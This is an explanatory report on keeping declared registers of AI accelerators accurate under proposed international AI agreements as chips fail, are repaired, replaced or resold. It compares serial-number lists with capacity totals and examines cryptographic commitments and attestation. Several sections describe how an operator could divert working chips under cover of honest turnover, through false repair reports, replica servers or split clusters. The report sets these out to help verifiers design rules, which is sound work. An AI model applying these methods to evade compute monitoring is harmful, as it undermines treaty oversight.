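# Keeping AI Chip Declarations Accurate When Hardware Fails, Is Repaired, Replaced or Resold

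## Chip declarations and how routine hardware turnover makes them wrong

A chip declaration is a list of AI chips that a state or company files with an outside body to show others how much AI computing power it holds and where. AI chips, also called accelerators, are data-center processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Researchers have proposed these declarations as groundwork for international agreements on AI, but no such treaty is in force. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study of US export controls, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) still treat AI agreements as something for the future.

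Accelerators break and go back to the vendor, sit in storage as spares, are replaced by newer models, and change owners. The declared list of chips, or register, can therefore be accurate when filed and wrong a month later, even if nobody cheated. A stale entry is one that was true when filed but no longer matches the hardware. The operator is the company or agency that runs the accelerators and reports on them, and the verifier is the body or state that checks those reports.

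### From die to rack

An accelerator starts as a pattern on a silicon wafer, which a factory cuts into dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the computing. A packaging plant then joins one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a sealed unit called a package. An H100 package holds one processor die and 80 gigabytes of memory. The package sits on a circuit board, and the board and its packages together are called a module. A server commonly holds eight H100 modules, and several servers share a rack. Newer designs are more tightly integrated. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, fills a rack with 72 accelerators that work as one machine.

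The module matters most for a declaration because it is the part that leaves the site separately. Data center technicians replace a faulty module with a working one rather than repairing dies or opening packages. The server looks the same, draws the same power and does the same work as before, but one serial number has left the site and another has arrived. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for monitoring AI hardware, says that serial numbers are often burned into the chip itself and can be read both electronically and by physical inspection.

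### What a declaration would contain and why states might want one

Two states may each be willing to limit AI development if the other does, but still reach no deal because neither can see whether the other complies. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma and argue that workable verification makes more agreements possible. They look to hardware because, as a physical asset, it is easier to put under verifiable control than data or algorithms. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-center computation but could after five years of serious effort.

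In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking accelerators to looking for data centers, because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites, covert sites may be hard to detect, and the chips come from a narrow supply chain that is easier to watch. They propose locating the accelerators once, either through self-reports and inspections or at the factory, and then keeping them under monitoring. Hardware turnover makes that continued monitoring difficult.

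The most explicit treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, one unit being the speed of a single H100. Their rules on declared facilities apply to any cluster above 16 units, so a building with two eight-H100 servers would be covered only if it added more capacity. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party would file a register of its clusters with a new international technical body. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the accelerators, the connections between them, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". Scher and colleagues say the political will for the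 agreement does not yet exist.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed treaty proposals and found that seven include a registry of chip locations, though the proposals differ in other ways.

Existing practice offers only partial models. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, holds license applications and export filings that show who bought what. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records add up shipments over time but do not show what is at a site now, and that the general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. The exception is a class of pre-approved foreign buyers, the Data Center Validated End Users, who must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. This is a working example of regular inventory reporting to a government, but it is designed for export licensing and covers only approved buyers.

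### Turnover in the proposals

Shavit's scheme relies on what he calls a chip-owner directory. Governments would watch the factories that make advanced chips and follow each wafer and die through packaging. The most recent holder would be responsible for anything that went missing on the way. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link the chip's unique identifier to that owner. The directory would then have to stay current, for example "when chips are resold or damaged". He expects data-center operators to manage this well, since they buy most of the hardware and are used to tracking expensive equipment.

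Shavit addresses lost chips in a footnote. If a large number of one owner's chips are lost or "destroyed beyond recognition", the verifier or an international consortium can investigate whether the owner is lying to escape oversight. Shavit calls this scenario rare, and for fires and shipwrecks he is probably right. But most accelerators that leave a data center leave intact and with paperwork, a few at a time, so no single departure is large enough to trigger an investigation.

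Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a similar system based on the history of nuclear inspection, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. States would declare the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of their advanced AI chips to an international organization and update it regularly. The chips could be only in production facilities, data centers, storage facilities, elimination facilities or, for a limited time, in transit between them. Repair shops are not on that list, so a broken module sent to one would be outside the permitted locations unless the treaty counted the shop as one of them.

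Scher and colleagues propose a more detailed procedure, in which each party would send an updated register at least every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad. The technical body would have to approve transfers beforehand, and inspectors could observe them. For a transfer across a border, the sending and receiving states would coordinate with the body on routing, custody and receipt. Emergency transfers for safety or security reasons could happen before notice was given, but notice would have to follow as soon as practicable. Broken and retired chips would still count as functional until the body had certified their destruction.

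These rules suit a company moving a thousand servers to a new building, but they fit the daily replacement of failed parts less well. The article of definitions has no entry for "transfer", so it is unclear whether moving a module from a rack to a spares cupboard counts as one. A company can't plan for a particular module to fail on a particular day, and a failed module is unlikely to qualify as a safety emergency. Read strictly, the clause would make the company wait two weeks before sending the module to the vendor.

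### A worked example

This example and the later calculations use a hypothetical site with 100,000 H100-class accelerators. Each year 4% of them leave their slots for repair, and the operator replaces the whole stock over a five-year cycle. The register is 90 days old when the next one arrives. The 90 days match the draft treaty, and the other values are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. Real repair rates would have to come from field data.

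| Flow out of the racks | Assumed rate | Per year | Per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 4% a year | 4,000 | about 990 |
| Refresh (planned replacement by newer models) | whole stock every five years | 20,000 | about 4,930 |
| Both | | 24,000 | about 5,920 |

The refresh figure is an average. Operators tend to buy in large batches, so a real site might retire almost no accelerators for three years and then empty a hall in a month. The sum also ignores the few accelerators that operators send for repair shortly before retiring them.

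On the day before an update is due, nearly 6% of the entries describe accelerators that are no longer in their slots. If the operator has refilled every slot, the racks also hold nearly 6,000 working accelerators whose serial numbers are not on the last register. The average error over the whole interval is about half that. The verifier could learn about most of the refresh in advance by matching the 14-day notices to the register. The roughly 990 repairs are harder to track this way because they are unplanned. If the notice rule did cover them, each failed module would wait 14 days, and at about 11 failures a day, some 150 dead modules would be in the building at any time.

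An operator could cut the delay by filing an inventory-change report as soon as an accelerator enters, leaves or changes status. This would keep the register more current, but the verifier would still have to decide whether to believe 24,000 departure reports a year.

### Why missing accelerators matter more than stale entries

Turnover leaves a register with entries for accelerators that are gone. It also leaves working accelerators that are unlisted, or listed only as broken or retired. The unlisted accelerators are the more serious error, mainly because of how a verifier would use the register. In Shavit's design, inspectors pick serial numbers from it at random and ask to see those chips. If they pick a stale entry, the operator has to produce the accelerator or explain where it went, but they can never pick an accelerator that isn't listed.

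*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on what the hardware is doing also cover only monitored chips. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so high confidence would require monitoring virtually all the relevant clusters.

The incentives to correct these two kinds of error also differ. Where an agreement limits or monitors capacity, an operator has reason to get a stale entry removed, because the operator is still accountable for hardware that is no longer there. Whoever holds an unlisted accelerator gains nothing by reporting it.

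Shavit expects older chips to lose importance gradually as hardware improves, but Scher and colleagues reply that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. They estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the size above which their draft bans training runs. That is 32 accelerator-years of work. If the 4,000 accelerators that leave the example site for repair in one year all ended up in one hidden cluster, they would finish that work in about three days. If only one in a hundred did, the resulting 40 would need a little under ten months.

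The conclusion depends heavily on the ban's threshold. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set it at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher. At that level, the 4,000 repaired accelerators would need eight years to complete the run, by which time it would probably be pointless. The 20,000 that the site retires in a year would need about 19 months. A treaty with a high threshold could therefore tolerate fairly sloppy records of repairs, but not of retirements. A treaty with a low threshold would need careful records of both.

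Finding a hidden cluster afterwards would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though they say this figure rests on a single open-source analysis. A cluster of 4,000 falls below that range. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that once an agreement tracks all new chips, the search for hidden capacity is needed only at entry, because nothing new can reach unmonitored channels. That follows only if accelerators already in the system stay there, and 24,000 a year leave the example site for ordinary reasons.

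### How honest error covers diversion

Diversion means moving declared accelerators to an undeclared place or use. One missing accelerator would be evidence of diversion if the register had no honest errors, but it is very little evidence when the register has a thousand honest discrepancies every quarter, and the operator can plausibly say that the accelerator failed and went back to the vendor. Baker describes a similar problem at storage sites, which could always say they had just shipped the chips inspectors were asking for, and he suggests a minimum holding period between receipt and dispatch. He also lists falsely reporting that chips have been melted down as one route to diversion.

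An operator who falsely reports a small number of working accelerators as failed each year would be hard to detect from repair totals alone. If failures at the example site occur independently, the yearly number of repairs would vary by chance around 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 63 (the square root of 4,000). An operator who reports 40 working accelerators as failed each year stays well inside that variation. Even a verifier who knew the true failure rate exactly would need about ten years of totals before the excess reached two standard deviations. Detection would take longer in practice because nobody knows the true rate exactly and real failures come in clusters, after a bad production batch or a cooling fault.

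The draft treaty would add a motive for overstating losses. It allows for limits on yearly chip production, set to leave room for replacing aging chips and modest expansion. An operator could then report working accelerators as dead, keep running them elsewhere, and claim new ones to replace them.

Diverters can also hide the fact that equipment has left. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegations, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left. An inventory based on those stickers would have shown nothing missing. A false repair report is easier to produce than a replica, which takes money and preparation, because it needs only one line in a file. An inspector can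 expose a replica by testing whether the machine runs, but a verifier can catch a false repair report only by comparing it with something the operator did not write, such as the vendor's own record of what came back.

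## Choosing between serial-number records and capacity totals

An operator can declare accelerators by filing a line for each one, with its serial number, model and location, or by filing a single figure for the computing capacity at each site. Missing accelerators are harder to hide with serial-number records because the operator has to falsify a line for each one, whereas an operator who declares only a total can sometimes remove working accelerators without filing anything false.

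Most proposals favor listing individual chips over declaring total capacity. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Fist and Grunewald on export controls with proposing a registry that owners must notify when they acquire, transfer or decommission a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to nuclear material accounting and rates it feasible in the near term.

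### How to measure capacity

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a measure that US export controls use to rate chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. An A100, the Nvidia model before it, does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 4,992. Because TPP includes the bit length, a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP at both lengths.

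The formula leaves out the extra speed that some chips get by skipping zeros in specially prepared data. Nvidia's data sheets often include it, so an operator who copied the wrong line would declare double the true capacity.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 15,824. An A100 performs 312 trillion, so it counts as about 0.315 H100-equivalents. The draft also uses 15,824 for a different quantity, the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillions of operations a second. The two figures match only because the first multiplies 989 by 16 bits and the second multiplies it by 16 chips.

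### Replacing 1,000 A100s with 500 H100s

Suppose an operator removes 1,000 A100s, in the version with 80 gigabytes of memory, and installs 500 H100s.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1,000 | 500 | −50% |
| Trillion 16-bit operations a second | 312,000 | 494,500 | +58% |
| H100-equivalents | about 315 | 500 | +58% |
| Memory, in gigabytes | 80,000 | 40,000 | −50% |

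A verifier who receives only the capacity total can see that the site has grown, but cannot tell whether the 1,000 A100s went to a recycler or to an undeclared building. Only 316 new H100s would have been enough to keep the total from falling.

The missing hardware is nearly 20 times the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. At half their rated speed, the A100s would take about 74 days to reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations. Converting them to H100-equivalents and using the draft's estimate for H100s would give 37 days, but that estimate assumes 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the A100 does not support. A unit based on one kind of arithmetic can therefore be a poor measure of how useful older hardware is for a particular job.

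An operator could make the total more informative with little extra work by splitting it by model, which would show the A100s dropping from 1,000 to zero. The operator could also report additions and removals separately, not just the net change. Adding memory to the declaration would help in this example but not in general, because newer accelerators have more memory. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice as much as an A100, so replacing 1,000 A100s with 500 B200s would raise the memory total.

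None of these additions addresses swapping one H100 for another. At the example site of 100,000 accelerators, the total stays the same whether the 4,000 modules removed for repair each year go to the vendor or to a hidden cluster. Over five years, 20,000 accelerators could be diverted to a hidden cluster this way.

### The case for totals

Capacity totals need far less paperwork than serial-number records. If the example site refills every slot, its 24,000 departures a year come with 24,000 arrivals, so a serial-number list needs 48,000 changes. A capacity declaration updated every 90 days needs about four new totals a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If all of them turned over at the example site's assumed rate, about 4.8 million would leave their slots each year. A database can easily handle that many records, but someone has to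 collect the reports.

Serial-number records are harder to collect once a chip has left its maker. Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis found that the US government could register chips at manufacture with the cooperation of only two or three American vendors, since Nvidia and AMD held over 95% of the market. Making foreign companies report later transfers among themselves would require a drastic expansion of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad, and the group expected allies to object. Turnover consists largely of these later movements, so the easier step, registration at manufacture, helps least with outdated entries.

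Totals also expose less about a company. A competitor could work out from a series of serial-number updates how often each model fails and when the operator replaces its hardware. But a total for each site still reveals the location and amount of computing power, which may matter more to a rival state than the serial numbers. Baker thinks states could accept disclosing locations, since nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

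Capacity totals also cause less trouble with honest repairs. When a technician replaces a failed H100 with a working one, the total is still right. A serial-number list has two errors until the next update, because it still includes the failed chip and omits its replacement. The example site's 990 repairs per quarter would therefore produce about 1,980 errors.

For some rules, the verifier needs a capacity total. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center shows that its declared work used so many of its chip-hours that too few remained for a forbidden training run. That calculation depends on how many accelerators were working and how fast they were, not on their serial numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the result with sensors that record power draw.

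### The case for serial numbers

With a serial-number list, the verifier can identify each missing accelerator, ask the operator what happened to it and compare the answer with outside records. If a capacity total is 40 H100-equivalents short, the verifier knows the size of the gap but not which accelerators went missing or when.

The list also makes inspection easier. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes both approaches among the tasks of a site visit, where inspectors could match chip identifiers to the declared inventory or confirm that the site's total computing power is below a threshold. With a list, they can check a random sample of chips, whereas to confirm a total they would have to count every chip at the site or rely on an indirect measurement such as power use.

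Serial numbers make it harder to pass off one accelerator as another. An operator with two sites could borrow accelerators from one to fill empty racks at the other before a visit, and a correct count would not reveal this. Baker notes that several US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties used serial numbers to help detect diverted missiles, and that nuclear inspectors use them to track fuel assemblies. The protection depends on inspectors reading the number from the chip itself rather than from a sticker.

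Baker also argues that detailed declarations are useful even when they are false, because they give a dishonest state more chances to contradict itself. If Russia declares how many missiles it has at each base, inspecting one base can expose a lie, whereas exposing a false national total would require knowing about many bases. Syria told nuclear inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but according to the shipping documents, the material was for acid filtration. By the same reasoning, a total for each site is better than a national one, and a list of accelerators is better still.

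Purchase records could fill some of the gaps in capacity totals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chipmakers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. Inspectors would compare the reports with factory output logs, customs papers and large users' purchase and deployment data. This is the only one of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that does not include a registry of chip locations. A verifier with these records could see, for example, that an operator had bought 120,000 accelerators but was declaring only 100,000. If the operator said the other 20,000 had broken, the verifier would need records of individual accelerators to test the claim.

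Capacity totals are therefore a reasonable basis for limiting how much computing a declared site does, but a poor one for detecting accelerators that have left the site.

### Mixed designs that researchers have proposed

The simplest compromise is to require serial numbers only above a certain size. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, measured by memory as well as speed. The memory limit matters for older hardware because 50 A100s would stay under the limit on speed, but 17 with 80 gigabytes each would exceed the limit on memory. Shavit would also exempt individual buyers, as long as they hold a small fraction of all chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests an exemption for users of small quantities.

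An operator could try to exploit the exemption by splitting retired hardware into groups small enough to stay off the register. The 1,000 A100s would make 63 such groups. The draft treaty forbids splitting clusters for this purpose. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that scattered chips work less efficiently, so an operator would need more of them, which makes a registry covering most of the world's stock hard to evade.

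Scher and colleagues considered registering every sale above one H100-equivalent but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once the large clusters are registered. That expectation looks too optimistic if operators keep retiring hardware, since refresh alone releases 20,000 accelerators a year at the example site. The draft's other rules, on transfers and on destroying retired chips, would have to keep these accelerators from becoming loose.

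Another option is to collect serial numbers from the chip trade and only summary figures from data centers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that producers, sellers and resellers report transfers of uniquely identified chips to a registry. Participating states could also share limited, aggregated information about their data centers and cloud computing jobs. This would spare operators much of the reporting work. How well it would track repairs depends on whether a warranty exchange counts as a transfer.

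### Keeping serial numbers private until someone asks

An operator could also keep the serial-number list private and give the verifier only totals and a cryptographic commitment to the list. A commitment is a short code that does not reveal the list's contents but would no longer match if the operator later changed the list. Researchers have worked out versions of this for nuclear weapons, but it is an inference that they would also work for accelerators.

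*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a scheme designed for North Korea, which might fear that a full declaration of its nuclear sites would serve as a target list. The state computes a code for each entry, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one code is left. It publishes only that last code. To reveal an entry later, it shows the entry and the few other codes needed to recompute the published one. Revealing one entry from a list of 100,000 accelerators would take 17 of these other codes.

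Each entry also contains a random number. This would be essential for accelerators because their serial numbers follow patterns, so an outsider could otherwise compute the code for every likely serial number and look for matches.

The scheme also lets a state prove that something is not on its list. Philippe and colleagues divide a map of North Korea into about 151,000 points and give each one an entry, even if it is empty. The state can then show whether it declared a particular place without revealing anything about the others. If operators did the same with serial numbers, an inspector who found an H100 in an undeclared building could ask one to prove whether that chip was on its list.

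The example in the paper assumes that North Korea agrees not to move weapons between sites, whereas accelerators move every day. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a design better suited to frequent changes. Each warhead has a "passport", and every move, repair or dismantling adds an entry linked to the one before. The owner sends the other side a cryptographic commitment to the entry and a mathematical proof that the change follows the treaty's rules, without disclosing the details. At agreed intervals, the other side can pick entries and ask to see particular fields, such as the location. If an event breaks a rule, such as when a blizzard delays a train, the owner has to flag it and give a reason, which the other side can dispute.

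A version for accelerators would also need to prove that the hidden list adds up to the declared total. It would have to handle about 130 changes a day at the example site, whereas Perry and Zhukov mention several updates a day. A commitment can show only that the operator has not changed its list since filing it, so it would not reveal that the operator had recorded a working accelerator as broken.

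### Reporting swaps in batches

A simpler way to reduce the reporting work is to report like-for-like replacements together. This too is an inference, though the draft treaty's 90-day register update already works partly this way. Each week, the operator would list the serial numbers removed and installed, and where each removed module went. It would still send separate notices for changes of model, changes of owner and any net loss of accelerators. The example site would file 52 repair reports a year, each covering about 77 swaps, and its serial-number records would be out of date for at most a week. The saving would disappear if the draft's 14-day notice rule applied to each failed module.

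## Deciding whether a repaired accelerator is still the same one

A list of serial numbers removed and installed works only if everyone agrees which number belongs to which accelerator. An accelerator carries several numbers in different parts, and a repair can separate those parts. Without an agreed rule, an honest repair can put one chip on the register twice or drop a working chip from it. The safest rule is to count packages, and to record the module's serial number and its place in the server as details that may change. But this rule works only if the chip can be read electronically, and many chips leave the register because they can't be read that way.

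### The identifiers an accelerator carries

Nvidia's management software reports several numbers for each GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell as accelerators). Nvidia describes the serial number as the one printed on the board. A second number, the UUID, identifies the GPU and does not appear on any label. Nvidia calls both permanent, but in describing the UUID it does not say whether the number is stored in the die or in memory on the board. It is therefore unclear from that description whether the UUID would stay with the package if someone moved it to another board.

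The H100 also holds a private key for attestation, in which a working chip proves its identity and firmware state. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the security software company Edgeless Systems, the factory burns this key into fuses, tiny switches in the die that can be set only once. Nvidia then issues a certificate for the matching public key. Nvidia introduced the on-die hardware that anchors attestation with the H100's generation, Hopper, so older chips such as the A100 lack it. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs.

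AMD also separates the chip from its board. Its management software lists one serial number for the chip and another for the board. According to *Misc AMDGPU driver information* in the Linux kernel documentation, the driver reads the board's serial number from a record on the board, and only on certain server cards. The driver also provides a unique ID that stays the same when the GPU moves to another machine. In AMD's sample output for its MI300A accelerator, the board's serial number is "N/A". For hardware like this, the register should record the chip's own number.

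The printed serial number is the easiest identifier to use. Nvidia's (2023) guide to finding it describes a sticker with a bar code and says that the driver can also read the number. Many servers' management controllers, small separate computers that monitor the hardware, can read it too. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article on finding a failed GPU, says that the UUID can also identify the part but the serial number is easier to search for. A register that held only UUIDs might therefore be hard to compare with repair records.

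Server and rack numbers show where an accelerator is. Nvidia's software reports the chassis serial number, the slot and a module ID, but tools number the same position differently. On one Lenovo H100 server, the socket marked 5 is slot 17 in Lenovo's software and module 5 in Nvidia's. The server's serial number can also depend on someone typing it correctly. Lenovo's *Update the Vital Product Data (VPD)*, written for a general-purpose server, requires technicians to re-enter it after replacing the system board.

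| Identifier | Where it resides | Readable when the chip is dead? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key (H100 and later Nvidia chips) | Fuses in the die | Not by attestation |
| Nvidia UUID | Unclear from its description; on no label | Only from earlier records, if the GPU does not respond |
| AMD chip serial number | Listed with the chip's own data | Only from earlier records, if the GPU does not respond |
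| Serial number in board memory | The module's circuit board | Depends on what failed |
| Printed module serial number | Sticker on the module | Yes |
| Server or rack serial number | Label and stored data on the server or rack | Yes, but it identifies only the location |

### Which identifiers survive a repair

Many faults can be repaired without a new part. When an Nvidia GPU finds certain uncorrectable memory errors, it takes the bad section out of use and substitutes spare memory after a reset. AMD's software also lists "retired" memory pages. The accelerator stays in its slot and keeps all its identifying numbers, so the register needs no change. If the memory is too damaged for this, the technician has to replace the whole module, because the memory is sealed inside the package.

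Power supplies are also a simple case. In its service manual for the DGX GB200, a rack-scale system, Nvidia (2025) lists power supplies, power management modules and cache drives as parts that customers can obtain and replace themselves, and none of these carries an accelerator's identity. If a power component on the module's own board fails, a repairer could replace it and leave the die and the board in place, so both numbers should stay the same. However, it is unclear how often repairers do this rather than exchange the module.

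The effect of a cooling repair depends on the server. Dell's *How to replace the GPU Module A100 on a PowerEdge XE9680* (2026) treats the heat sinks and the module as separate parts. Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* describes the GPU and heat sink as one part that must not be separated. On that server, a damaged heat sink would mean a new module with a new serial number, even though the old chip still works.

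Repairs to the baseboard, the large board that holds a server's eight modules, vary even more. Lenovo's *Remove the H100/H200 GPU baseboard* has technicians take each GPU off the old baseboard before installing a replacement, which implies that they refit the same GPUs. Lenovo also has them remove the GPUs on its newer B200 servers. But Dell tells technicians replacing an A100 baseboard not to remove the GPUs, because the new baseboard comes with eight new ones attached. A report of "baseboard replaced" alone could therefore mean that no accelerators changed or that all eight did.

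The hardest case is moving a package from a damaged board to a good one. The vendor manuals described above only cover replacing whole modules or larger boards, and it is unconfirmed whether repairers often move packages between AI accelerator boards. A register still needs a rule for this case, because the attestation key moves with the package while the printed serial number stays on the old board.

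The table compares the accelerator in the slot after each repair with the one that was there before. For the package move, it assumes the repaired module returns to its old slot.

| Repair | Die identity and key | Module serial number | Server and slot | Confirmed practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heat sink or cold plate replaced | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
| Heat sink replaced where it is part of the module | New | New | Same | Follows from Lenovo's instructions |
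| Power supply replaced | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
| Power component on the module replaced | Same | Same, unless the repairer relabels it | Same | No |
| Module swapped | New | New | Same | Yes |
| Baseboard swapped, old modules refitted | Same | Same | Same server; slots may be shuffled | Implied by Lenovo's instructions |
| Baseboard swapped, new modules supplied | New for all eight | New for all eight | Same | Yes, for the A100 |
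| Package moved to another board | Same | New | Same | No |
| Memory fault bypassed | Same | Same | Same | Yes |

### Testing three rules for identity

The register could attach an accelerator's identity to the package, the module or the server slot. For most repairs in the table, the package and module rules produce the same result. They differ when a package is moved to a different board or when one module carries several packages.

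**A package moves to a new board.** Suppose module A's board fails but its package still works, and a repairer moves the package to board B, which has never been on the register. Under the package rule, the register has one entry both before and after the repair, and only the board's number changes. An inspector who relies on stickers would still be confused, because the module now has board B's sticker.

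Under the module rule, the operator can truthfully report that board A is scrap and even show it to an inspector. If nobody registers board B, the register no longer lists a working accelerator, even though nobody filed a false statement. If the operator instead registers B as a new arrival while A is still listed as under repair, the register counts one chip twice. Board B might also come from another listed accelerator whose own package the repairer removed. In that case, the register would keep an entry for B but have none for the removed package, which matters if that package still works.

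The slot rule gives the right answer if the repaired module goes back to its old slot, but the operator will probably have filled that slot in the meantime. The repaired module then comes back as a spare, and a register of slots has no line for it. If the operator lists spares separately, installs one and forgets to take it off that list, the register counts it twice.

**Modules in newer Nvidia systems normally carry several packages.** Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL*, a trade press report, describes boards with one CPU and two GPUs. Nvidia's *Hardware*, a guide to the DGX GB200, lists 18 trays per rack, each with four GPUs. The server maker HPE says a related product, the GB200 NVL4, links four B200 GPUs and two CPUs. Lenovo has technicians lift the GB200 NVL4 board out of its tray as a unit.

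If one of the four GPUs fails and the technician replaces the whole board, the operator records four departures and four arrivals under the package rule, and can mark one departing GPU as failed and three as working. The rule has to be written in terms of packages rather than dies, because a B200 has two processor dies in one package and a register of dies would count it twice.

The module rule gives the four-GPU board one entry. If the verifier reads this as one accelerator, the register undercounts by three from the start. Adding a GPU count to the entry fixes this, but marking the board "failed" because of one bad GPU would still label three working GPUs as failed. If 100 such boards left a site in a year because of one bad GPU each, 300 working GPUs would leave with them.

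Nvidia warns that GPUs on the same board may have the same board serial number. For a board with four GPUs, an operator who exported the numbers from Nvidia's software could file four entries with the same serial number, and a database that deletes duplicates would keep only one.

The slot rule would show no change, since one full tray has replaced another. The four GPUs that were removed would no longer be on the register. A capacity total has the same weakness.

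| Identity follows | Package moved to an unlisted board | Board with four packages replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Correct count, but the sticker no longer matches | Correct count |
| Module | Loses the chip, or counts it twice during the repair | Misses three GPUs unless the entry gives a count; "failed" hides working ones |
| Server slot | Correct only if the module returns to its slot | Loses all four GPUs that left |

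The package rule is the best of the three, though it is more work. Operators would have to collect the chip's own number as well as the number on the sticker, and repairers would have to report any package they moved. The slot rule is useful only as a record of location.

### Why a dead chip cannot prove its identity

Attestation provides the strongest evidence for the package rule. The chip starts up, runs firmware signed by its maker and measures its own state. The verifier sends it a fresh random number so that the operator cannot replay an old report. The chip returns a report signed with a key that traces back to the one in its fuses. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the measurements against published reference values. Nvidia runs a public service that provides the certificates.

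Outside verifiers would still depend heavily on the manufacturer. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study of the H100's security system, pieces together how the system works from scattered sources because Nvidia has not published a full specification. A rival state might not accept proof that rests on a US company's undisclosed design.

Attestation can confirm that a listed accelerator is present and working, but not that a missing one is broken, because a chip that doesn't respond may be dead, unplugged or running in another building. A chip that doesn't start cannot attest to its identity, so when a dead accelerator leaves the register, the only evidence of which one it is comes from the sticker, any number still readable from the board's memory, and the operator's paperwork. People can alter labels and stored numbers, so a matching sticker on a dead module is only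 moderate evidence that it is the listed one.

This gap is useful to what Shavit calls a "covert adversary", someone who will break the rules only if they can still appear to comply. Such an operator could present a dead module under a working module's number and keep the working one elsewhere.

The verifier can make a dead chip easier to identify by acting before it fails. When an accelerator first enters the register, the operator could have it attest while an inspector or the manufacturer records which sticker goes with which key. Without that record, the sticker on a dead module isn't reliable evidence of which chip is underneath. Regular attestation afterwards would show when the chip last worked. If a chip now reported dead attested last week, its whereabouts are unverified for only a few days, rather than for, say, ten months.

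Many accelerators that need repair still partly work. A GPU with a memory fault, for example, may still start and sign a report. A rule could require operators to attempt attestation before removing any accelerator, and to keep the error log if the attempt fails. Nobody has published what share of accelerators needing repair could still attest. If 90% could, 400 of the example site's 4,000 yearly repairs would still have to be checked using labels and paper records. That is 25 times the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s.

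The verifier could also keep the public keys of accelerators reported dead. If one of those accelerators later attested for a new owner, that would show the report was false. This would catch careless resale more often than a hidden cluster, because the cluster's operator has no reason to attest to anyone. Revoking the chip's certificate would not disable the chip, because an H100 can do ordinary work with its confidential-computing mode switched off.

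### Linking old and new serial numbers

If the register keeps only the latest serial number for each accelerator, it loses the history that a verifier needs after a repair. Parent-and-child records would preserve that history. A package is the child of a module, the module is the child of a server, and the server may belong to a rack. Each link has a start and end date. When a part moves, the operator closes the old link and opens a new one without deleting anything. The operator also links a replaced module to its successor. This is a proposal, not existing practice in AI agreements, though it resembles the warhead "passports" that Perry and Zhukov describe.

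Here is how the records might look for package P1, which starts on module A and returns from repair on module B:

| Day | Event | Change to the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P1 is working in socket 5 | P1 belongs to module A; A belongs to the server |
| 40 | Technician removes module A | A's link to the server closes; A is "in repair" |
| 41 | Module C, carrying package P3, fills socket 5 | C's link to the server opens |
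| 75 | Repairer moves P1 to board B | P1's link to A closes and its link to B opens; A is "scrapped, replaced by B" |
| 90 | Module B returns to the site | B is "spare" |

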